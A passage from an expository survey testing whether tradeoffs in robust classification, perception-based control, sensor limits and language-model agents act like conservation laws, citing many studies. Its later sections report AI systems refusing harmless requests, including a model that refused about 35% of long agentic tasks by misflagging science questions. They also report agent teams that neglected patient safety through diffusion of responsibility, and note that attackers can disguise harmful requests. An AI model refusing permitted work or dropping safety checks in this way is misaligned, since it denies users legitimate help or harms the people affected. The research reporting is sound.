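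The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also be well separated, even though that distribution provably has the tradeoff. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, so the attacker can shift each feature by 0.06. Among 50,000 examples, the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the 0.12 that the argument needs. This is because two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one of 10,000 noisy features. Separation in a finite sample proves that a robust classifier exists for those images, but not that it would work on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy over the whole distribution.

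Human vision is better evidence, since people recognise objects accurately even after small changes to the pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts this but points out that a robust classifier may exist without being learnable from data. The paper constructs a family of tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy on these tasks, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result concerns an average over constructed tasks, so it doesn't settle what is learnable from photographs.

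### Where the frontier stands

Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that the robust networks of 2020 had room to improve. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. TRADES, a method that penalises networks whose output changes sharply near a training image, gave 85.6% clean and 46.6% robust accuracy at one setting. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised these to 86.4% and 49.0%. On MNIST, robust training of a larger network did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.6% against 99.5% with ordinary training, and it raised robust accuracy from 86.0% to 98.7%.

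Robust models have since improved a lot. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard, all published by 2024, with models that had no robust training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against a combination of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%.

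Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Two robust models appeared to beat their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points. The CIFAR-10 case, which used a different measure of attack size, disappears when the architectures must match exactly. The ImageNet case may partly reflect better training, because Bunzel's ImageNet baselines used the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones.

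This tradeoff fails the second test for a conservation law, because no total stays the same across classifiers. It also fails the fifth, since better methods have improved both scores. More data alone has a less obvious effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. The attacker tailors each alteration to the classifier, but the set of permitted alterations is the same for every classifier, so the scores are comparable.

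A one-sided bound may still exist for real images if they contain enough useful features that an attacker can easily reverse, but explaining it would not require Bode's integral. A classifier that labels one image at a time has no feedback loop, and therefore no delay that could cause a waterbed effect.

### Balancing a pole from camera images

A controller that acts on camera images does have a feedback loop. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that such controllers face a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. An estimator tuned to the noise in its training data tends to do badly when the real sensor behaves differently. Training it on more varied data makes it more robust but less accurate under the original conditions.

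In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether a limit from classical theory applies to learned controllers. In their simulation, a cart has to balance a one-metre pole while a camera sees only the pole's lower part. The controller receives the position of the highest visible point 50 times a second. This position is either exact or estimated by a neural network from depth or colour images. The estimation error is about eight times as large with colour images as with depth images.

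The less of the pole is visible, the harder the problem. Hiding the top gives the plant an unstable zero $q$ in addition to its unstable pole $p$, and any stabilising linear controller must then amplify sensor noise at some frequency by at least

$$\left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right| .$$

An analogous bound applies to nonlinear controllers while the pole stays near upright, where the plant is almost linear. As the visible height falls, $q$ moves towards $p$ and the bound rises. The table gives the bound for the simulated cart and the percentage of trials in which each kind of controller kept the pole up for the full 500 steps. The reinforcement-learning agent chose its actions from the last 200 readings. The other controller was designed from a linear model fitted to data, using $H_\infty$ design, a standard robust-control method.

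| Visible height | Least peak noise amplification | Reinforcement learning: exact / depth / colour | $H_\infty$ control: exact / depth / colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 100 / 100 / 58 | 76 / 66 / 35 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100 / 99 / 1 | 57 / 41 / 31 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100 / 69 / 0 | 26 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The prediction was right about the general trend. Success fell as the bound rose, and noisy readings did more harm when less of the pole was visible.

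But the bound doesn't explain the bottom row, where both kinds of controller failed every time even though exact readings have no sensor noise to amplify. Another result from Xu and colleagues shows that the plant itself didn't cause these failures. They designed a controller from a model fitted to recordings of the full state, then ran it on camera readings alone. At a visible height of 0.7 metres, it could recover from a tilt of 6.3 degrees using colour images, with the cart initially at rest. The trials in the table started with tilts of at most 2.9 degrees, though with some initial motion. The failures in the bottom row therefore probably reflect what the controllers had learned. Some of the $H_\infty$ controllers kept the pole up for only 4 to 14 steps on average, when it would have stayed up for about 25 without any control.

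The reinforcement-learning agents also took longer to learn in the harder settings. Each agent needed more than 500,000 readings, or nearly three hours of simulated time, to reach its final performance. The $H_\infty$ method levelled off with fewer than 20,000 readings, though usually at a lower success rate. Differences in the amount of training data complicate these results. Training stopped after 10,000 episodes, and an episode ended when the pole fell, so agents that kept failing collected less data than agents that succeeded.

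Lee and colleagues offer their bound on excess cost, discussed in an earlier section, as a theoretical explanation for such results. They add that giving a policy a history of readings, as Xu and colleagues did, doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. But their theorem covers only linear policies, so it doesn't strictly apply to the neural networks in this experiment.

The noise-amplification bound does well on the ordered tests, although it is only one-sided. It is defined for the linearised plant and applies to every stabilising controller. Collecting more data doesn't change it, but seeing more of the pole does. The success rates do less well, because a better model raised performance with the same sensor, so their drop to zero in the table does not by itself establish a physical limit.

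### Bounds on any policy that uses a given sensor

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, bound the reward directly. Their result covers every policy that relies on a given sensor, whatever its size or training method. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, let $R_0$ be the best expected reward without looking at the sensor, and let $I$ be the mutual information between the sensor reading and the true state. The best expected reward with the sensor is then at most the largest $R$ that satisfies

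$$R\log_2\frac{R}{R_0}+(1-R)\log_2\frac{1-R}{1-R_0}\;\le\; I .$$

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Only one side is clear, and each side is equally likely to be clear. Without a sensor, the robot succeeds half the time. A sensor that identifies the clear side correctly nine times out of ten provides 0.53 bits, and the largest $R$ the bound allows is then 0.9. The robot reaches this limit by following the sensor, so the bound is exact here.

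In a harder example, a robot chooses among ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders and receives a reward of 1 if it avoids a collision. Majumdar and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that no policy can succeed more than 79% of the time using a depth sensor that measures distance along five rays. A network they trained with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86% of the time, a rate that no amount of training could therefore achieve with the five-ray sensor.

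For longer tasks, the method works backwards from the last step. It requires a finite set of actions and must enumerate every possible sequence of them, so ten actions over 20 steps would give $10^{20}$ sequences. It also calculates the sensor's information from the states the robot would visit *without* feedback. A good controller keeps the state in a narrow range, where the sensor provides less information, so the method overestimates that information and the bound is too loose.

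### The Gibbs variational bound

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, correct for this. They work with costs instead of rewards and start from a general inequality. For any cost $J$, any $\beta>0$ and any two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over what might happen (with $Q$ allowing everything that $P$ does),

$$\mathbb E_P[J]\;\ge\;-\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E_Q\bigl[e^{-\beta J}\bigr]-\frac1\beta D(P\|Q),$$

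where $D(P\|Q)$ measures how much the two distributions differ. Let $P$ describe the real loop. Let $Q$ describe an imaginary loop in which the sensor readings have nothing to do with the state. Feedback is useless in the imaginary loop, so a fixed list of actions does as well there as any policy, which makes the first term on the right computable. The best choice of $Q$ makes $D(P\|Q)$ equal to the sum, over all steps, of the information that each reading contains about the current state. The result is a lower bound on cost that falls as the sensor gets more informative.

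The next step uses the cost to limit the information. Their simplest example is

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+u_k+w_k,\qquad y_k=x_k+v_k,$$

with a cost of $x_k^2+u_k^2$ per step. The noise $w_k$ has variance 0.01 and the sensor noise $v_k$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. If a controller achieves an average cost of $J$, the mean square of the state can't exceed $J$, so a reading provides on average at most $\tfrac12\ln(1+J/\sigma^2)$ nats. A lower cost therefore means less information, and less information means a higher lower bound. At one value of $J$, the assumed cost and the resulting bound are equal. No controller can go below that value, because it would need more information than its own low cost allows.

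The optimal cost is known in this example, and Pacelli and Theodorou report that their bound is more than half of it when $\sigma$ is about 2 and more than 80% of it when $\sigma$ is about 10. These are very poor sensors, since the uncontrolled state has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Over a long run, the best controller's cost is about 15% lower than the cost of doing nothing when $\sigma=2$ and about 1% lower when $\sigma=10$, so the bound is tightest where the sensor hardly matters. The bound is looser with better sensors partly because the method adds up the information from successive readings as if none of it overlapped.

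The method also handles nonlinear plants. For a simulated car following a figure of eight with a fairly accurate position sensor ($\sigma=0.1$), the bound is about 10% of the cost of a standard controller. Without the correction, the bound is negative in this example and therefore uninformative.

Neither result is a conservation law. A better sensor relaxes both bounds, and a policy that falls short of the bound can improve without getting worse at anything else. The results do better on the last test because they limit the reward or cost itself.

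### What robust training costs in nominal reward

Robust reinforcement learning prepares a policy for environments that differ from the training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which the designer starts from a nominal environment and specifies how far the real one may depart from it. The aim is to find the policy that maximises reward in the worst environment within that range. The nominal cost is how much less reward this policy earns in the nominal environment than the best policy for that environment would.

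A robust policy can perform as well in the nominal environment as the ordinary one. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which gives a reward of 1 if a gate is open and 0 otherwise, or a long route, which always gives 0.85. In the nominal environment, the gate is open 90% of the time. If the designer allows for an error of 0.02 in this probability, the short route's expected reward is still at least 0.88, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. If the designer allows for an error of 0.2, the short route's expected reward could fall to 0.70, so the robust policy takes the long route. It loses 0.05 in the nominal environment and gains 0.15 in the worst one, so this isn't an exact exchange of nominal reward for worst-case reward.

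The experiment on policy complexity in the previous section measured this general kind of loss in nominal performance. The guarantees of Ghosh and colleagues don't determine how large the loss is, because they compare a policy's worst-case reward with the best achievable worst-case reward.

Their work also shows that robustness can require more data. The agent learns only in the nominal environment, where the events that matter most in the worst case may be rare or never happen. Without an assumption that rules out events the nominal environment never produces, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. A simulator that generates those events on demand would ease the problem, so this data requirement fails the fifth test.

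### Where the assumptions of the entropy bound fail

Many reinforcement-learning environments have a finite number of states. Differential entropy is then undefined, and ordinary entropy can't grow without bound, as entropy does in an unstable linear plant. In a game with 100 states, uncertainty about the state never exceeds about 6.6 bits, so there is no counterpart to the unstable poles in Bode's formula. Random events may still force the agent to keep gathering information, as with the randomly flipping bit in an earlier section.

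Episodes that reset cause a different problem because the entropy bounds describe long-run averages. The pole in the balancing experiment contributes 0.09 bits per step, or 46 bits over a full 500-step episode, which is enough for the long-run bound to be informative. But the pole would stay up for the first 25 steps without any control, so the controller needs no information during them. The limit may therefore never constrain a policy tested only on short episodes.

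The reward may also be insensitive to the quantity that the theorem restricts. In the balancing task, the agent earns 1 for every step on which the pole is within 15 degrees of upright and the cart is on its track. A policy that lets the pole sway by 10 degrees can score as well as one that holds it still. The entropy inequality sets a minimum size for the error, but if that minimum is a fraction of a degree, it doesn't affect the score.

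Finally, a policy often influences which disturbances it meets. A gust hits an aircraft whatever the autopilot does, but the delivery robot avoids the uncertain gate by taking the long route. The framework of Ghosh and colleagues allows for this by giving each combination of state and action its own range of possible outcomes. A policy that has moved to a calmer part of the environment may therefore appear to have beaten a limit that applies only under the disturbances it avoided.

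## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and can run tools such as a web search or a compiler by writing commands. Like the learning agents discussed earlier, it is a causal controller, so whether the entropy inequality applies depends on the rest of the loop.

### A program-repair loop

Program repair is one of the clearest examples. The loop in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) starts with code that has failed a test. Software runs the code on a test case and sends the model a prompt containing any failure message, and the model tries to correct the code. This repeats until the code passes or the model stops making progress.

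Suppose an agent uses such a loop to keep a program working while other people change the software around it. The parts correspond as follows.

| Control theory | Program repair |
|---|---|
| Plant | The program, its libraries and the machine that runs them |
| Controller | The model, its instructions and everything it has read so far |
| Disturbance | An outside change, such as a library update that breaks a function |
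| Error | The difference between what the program does and what it should do, which the agent sees only through test results |
| Correction | An edit to the code |
| Delay | The time from the breaking change to the first edit that responds to it |

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses a different mapping, with the language model as the plant, its mistakes as the disturbance and the correction prompt as the control input. On 440 reasoning tasks, asking GPT-4 to reconsider raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2%. The loop overshot on 22.7% of tasks, meaning its estimate of the error rose after a correction, and oscillated between answers on 14.5%. A method that diagnoses the type of error and can return to an earlier answer reached 79.8% accuracy, with overshoot on 8.2% of tasks and oscillation on 3.6%. All three measures improved together, so these results show no waterbed effect. However,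 the error estimate comes from the model's own checks, so the overshoot rate can miss corrections that made an answer worse.

### Where the mapping fails

The proof of the entropy balance uses a Jacobian with determinant 1, but tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, have no derivatives or differential entropy. They do have ordinary entropy, and a balance would still hold if, for any given past, different disturbances always produced different errors. The breakfast forecasts in an earlier section met this condition, but test results often don't. If a library update breaks one of eight functions at random, the disturbance has 3 bits of entropy. A test suite that returns only "pass" or "fail" returns "fail" in all eight cases, so its result has 0 bits.

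Software can also be copied and reset. An aircraft meets each gust once, but a repair agent can try ten patches on ten copies of the program and deliver only one that works. Failures on the copies never reach the users, so delay takes up more of the agent's time and computation but doesn't force it to make the delivered program worse. If each independent attempt succeeds 30% of the time, five attempts include at least one success 83% of the time, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) notes that controlled re-evaluations have traced a substantial part of the reported gains from self-repair to model capability and extra sampling.

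The agent can learn of a breaking change from release notes, search results or messages from colleagues before any test fails. This is side information, and an engineer using the bound from the earlier section would have to count the bits in each source.

The disturbance may also depend on the agent. A repair agent introduces many of the bugs it has to fix, and reviewers, users and attackers react to what it writes. In Wu and colleagues' mapping, every disturbance comes from the model.

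### Language models as dynamical systems

*When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats language models as state-space systems to study which states a user can steer them into and how much their outputs reveal about their internal state.

Classical limits apply most directly when a language model supervises a physical process. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) analyses a system in which a conventional controller acts every few milliseconds and a language model updates the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. The model takes time to compute, so its choices are based on old data. The loop stays stable if the controller, with ideal settings, keeps deviations bounded under bounded disturbances, and the model's mistakes have a bounded effect on the control action. The remaining deviation grows with the size of those mistakes and the time between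 model calls.

The conventional controller has to stabilise the system. If deviations grow like $e^{3t}$, with $t$ in seconds, they grow about 400-fold during a two-second wait for the language model. Bounded mistakes are also a strong assumption, so an engineer would probably need software that rejects extreme settings. But the conventional controller and the language model together still form one causal controller, so the entropy inequality limits how well they can suppress outside disturbances.

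Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, instead treat a conversation as the control loop. The model is the plant, the user's prompts are the inputs, and a scoring function turns each reply into a measurement, such as its length or formality. Their method estimates which measurements a user can reach by sampling many prompts. If the measurement has $N$ possible values, then

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\;\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

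independent samples are enough to observe, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every value that occurs with probability $p$ or more. For ten values and $p=\delta=0.05$, this takes 104 samples. The result requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it holds only for the chosen prompts, starting texts and scoring function. A value that never appears may still be reachable through a prompt that the sampling rarely produces.

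In one experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a given level of formality and gave feedback over five turns. Without examples in the first prompt, none of the three models tested could reach every level. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of starting texts. The models often overshot the requested level, although the feedback stated both that level and the story's actual formality. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones could reach more levels, so the failure to reach every level is a limit of particular models.

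Cheng and colleagues also point out that a model can reach only countably many scores, even on a continuous scale. The differential entropy of such a score is minus infinity, so the entropy argument still fails when we score text numerically.

A loop's behavior can depend on the prompt as well as the model. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) represents texts as vectors and tracks them as a model repeatedly transforms its own output. With the same model, repeated paraphrasing brought the texts closer together, but under repeated negation they never settled. Such analysis can help an engineer predict whether a loop will converge, but it does not provide a conserved total.

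### What an agent can learn from its observations

Mutual information is well defined for text, so some information limits carry over. By the data-processing inequality, if a message $M$ depends on the correct answer $Y$ only through some context $C$, then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C).$$

Rewriting or summarising the context can't add information about the answer. For a repair agent, each pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit about the fault. If there are 1,000 equally likely faults and the agent has no other evidence, it needs at least ten results to be sure of finding the right one. Majumdar and colleagues' bound on reward also applies to a single decision, if we count everything the agent has read as its sensor reading.

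*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to compare a single agent to a team of agents that exchange messages. An agent with the full context could write the same messages itself and then decide as the team would, so its lowest achievable error is no higher than the team's. For example, suppose a log identifies which of four equally likely modules failed, but a summary narrows it only to the first two or the last two. Someone who sees only the summary can name the right module at most half the time.

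That comparison is between the best possible decisions, and real models may fall far short of them. Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning, single agents averaged 39.0% accuracy and debating agents 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the averages were 29.0% and 37.0%. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument for a single agent holds only if both systems have the same reasoning budget and the single agent loses no ability over long contexts. The argument need not apply when the task divides the context between agents or lets them use separate tools.

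*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to debates in which agents see only the previous round's outputs. Their information about the original evidence can't increase from round to round unless someone consults the evidence again. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that two methods with the same information limit can differ greatly in what they discover with finite resources.

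A poor result therefore doesn't prove that information was missing. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes messages that lack the necessary information from failures to use information that was sent. In one of its tasks, two agents each see one connector, and a third party has to predict whether the connectors match. Each agent alone puts the probability of a match at one half, whatever it sees, so the third party learns nothing from these probabilities. It can tell whether the connectors match if the agents report the connector types instead.

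### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Some tradeoff is automatic when a filter refuses every request whose risk score is above a threshold, because lowering the threshold blocks more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. A more accurate score can reduce both the number of harmful requests the filter allows and the number of harmless ones it refuses.

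*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models with publicly available weights. The table gives some of its results on OR-Bench, a collection of requests, including harmless ones that look risky.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
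| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates had a correlation of only −0.03. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both errors than Llama-3-8B, so the two rates don't add up to a fixed total. Newer models didn't always improve. On another benchmark, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Two AI judges graded the responses and disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful.

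A near-zero correlation across models can hide a tradeoff that appears when developers train any one of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that instruction tuning which made attacks less successful also increased refusals of harmless prompts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line across training configurations ($R^2=0.77$), and training for both goals at once only moved the agents along it. But the training data included models that scored highly on both, and the paper describes a simple way to do so, which is to gather information and then offer the user options without acting. The line therefore describes the results of these training runs and doesn't establish a limit on what agents can achieve.

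OpenAI improved the trade-off between helpfulness and safety by changing what it rewarded. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores the answer itself, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. A dangerous answer scores zero and a bare refusal scores low, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can.

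Tests of the method compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers judged anonymous answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: new method | 90% | 53% |
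| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (new method) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. Automated grading of the controlled pair still found a small loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also reports a better balance from rewarding a model's reasoning and its final answer separately. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance among the open models of its class and size that they tested.

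Developers still choose where on the frontier to operate. Anthropic tuned the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, although they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also found that the model very rarely refused unnecessarily on prompts about user wellbeing, bias and its usage policy. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators saw the model refuse about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agentic work. It had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. These rates come from very different mixes of requests, so they can't be combined into one tradeoff curve.

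### Resisting wrong corrections and accepting right ones

A model that never changes its answer resists wrong corrections but also ignores right ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects by asking a model multiple-choice questions and then telling it "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not its answer was right. The model could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

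| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

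Longer replies moved the frontier for Qwen3-8B and for Qwen3-4B on science questions, because the models corrected many more wrong answers without abandoning more right ones. On general knowledge questions, longer replies led Qwen3-4B to correct more wrong answers but also to abandon more right ones. The user's challenge contained no information about the right answer, so the extra corrections came from more computation on the same question.

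An experiment with only short replies could have suggested a strict tradeoff between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it hold its position when it had to answer without reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to 0%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

The overall effect of a challenge also depends on how often the model was right at first. If the model abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, accuracy rises only when initial accuracy is below $c/(c+k)$. With long replies on general knowledge, this threshold was 76% for Qwen3-4B and its initial accuracy was 66%, so challenges raised its accuracy.

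The tradeoff between resisting misleading suggestions and accepting correct ones also varies with training method, so it is at least partly due to design. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with a user then hesitantly suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. A reinforcement-learning method raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%, and the models still resisted misleading suggestions well. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that reasoning before answering protects right answers more than wrong ones.

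### Corrupted inputs

There is less evidence on whether agents must give up ordinary task success to withstand corrupted inputs. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted four parts of an agent's interaction in three ways and compared paired runs on two benchmarks. Corruption consistently reduced success, and where it entered mattered more than its form. Agents often passed on altered information without noticing. These results show that corruption does harm, but to establish a tradeoff, researchers would also have to show that training agents to withstand it makes them worse on clean inputs. Because the comparison doesn't establish a frontier between robustness and ordinary task success, it can't show whether such a frontier has moved.

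*AgentPerturb* found that successful runs with corrupted inputs could use substantially more computation, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a task needs ten tool readings, each wrong 2% of the time. An agent that accepts them all will have all ten right 82% of the time. If it takes each reading three times and uses the majority, and if the errors are independent, that figure rises to 99%. This takes three times as many tool calls but doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Repetition doesn't help if the source itself contains a false record, because all three readings will return the same error.

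### Safety in teams of agents

A team of agents can make a worse tradeoff than one of its members would make alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks designed so that safety and business goals conflict. In one, Claude models built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, even a perfect system could catch only half the cases within budget.

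A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. On the sepsis task, the team caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. More capable models therefore didn't consistently have larger or smaller gaps.

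Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system or to fix a problem outside their own part. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column adjusts for whether any agent tested the system, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

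| Arrangement | Gain (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The adjustment removed most of the safety lead's effect but hardly any of the specification's, which suggests that the specification worked by making agents more cautious. Using both was most reliable across models and tasks, while either alone gave uneven results. The link between responsibility and safety was weaker on the news task, and all the models came from one company.

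These changes moved the teams along the tradeoff towards safety but didn't move the frontier outward, because the two scores are defined as near opposites. The gap between teams and single agents, however, comes from how the teams were designed. Every agent in a team could read the shared files and run the software, so the team had access to the evidence of harm.

### Inputs that no agent can tell apart

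A hard limit remains when different situations produce the same input. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that if prompts carry too little information to distinguish a set of tasks, some error remains regardless of model size or the amount of training data. This error affects tasks that the agent actually receives, unlike the losses in no-free-lunch theorems.

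One example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the true severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each report covers an interval of width 0.1. The best estimate is the interval's midpoint, with a root-mean-square error of 0.029. No model can do better from the report alone. A 100-point scale would cut the error to 0.0029, and a photograph might also help.

The same reasoning gives an exact law for some refusals. Suppose two people send identical requests for dangerous technical details, with identical context. One has a legitimate need and the other intends harm. An agent that supplies the details with probability $r$ must do so for both, so

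$$P(\text{withhold}\mid\text{legitimate})+P(\text{supply}\mid\text{harmful})=(1-r)+r=1 .$$

This total is the same for every policy, so more training data or computation doesn't change it. If the two groups' requests differ somewhat, the total can vary between policies, but it is at least $1-V$, where $V$ is the total variation distance between the groups' requests. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of requests, between the two groups' probabilities of producing a request in the set. If $V=0.9$, for example, the two error rates add up to at least 10%.

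Yuan and colleagues' method softens this limit by giving both people general, safe help, but the limit still applies to the dangerous details, which the agent must either supply or withhold. Knowing who is asking can relax the limit. For example, Anthropic gives a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Attackers can tighten the limit by wording their requests like legitimate ones, which reduces $V$ and raises the minimum total error.
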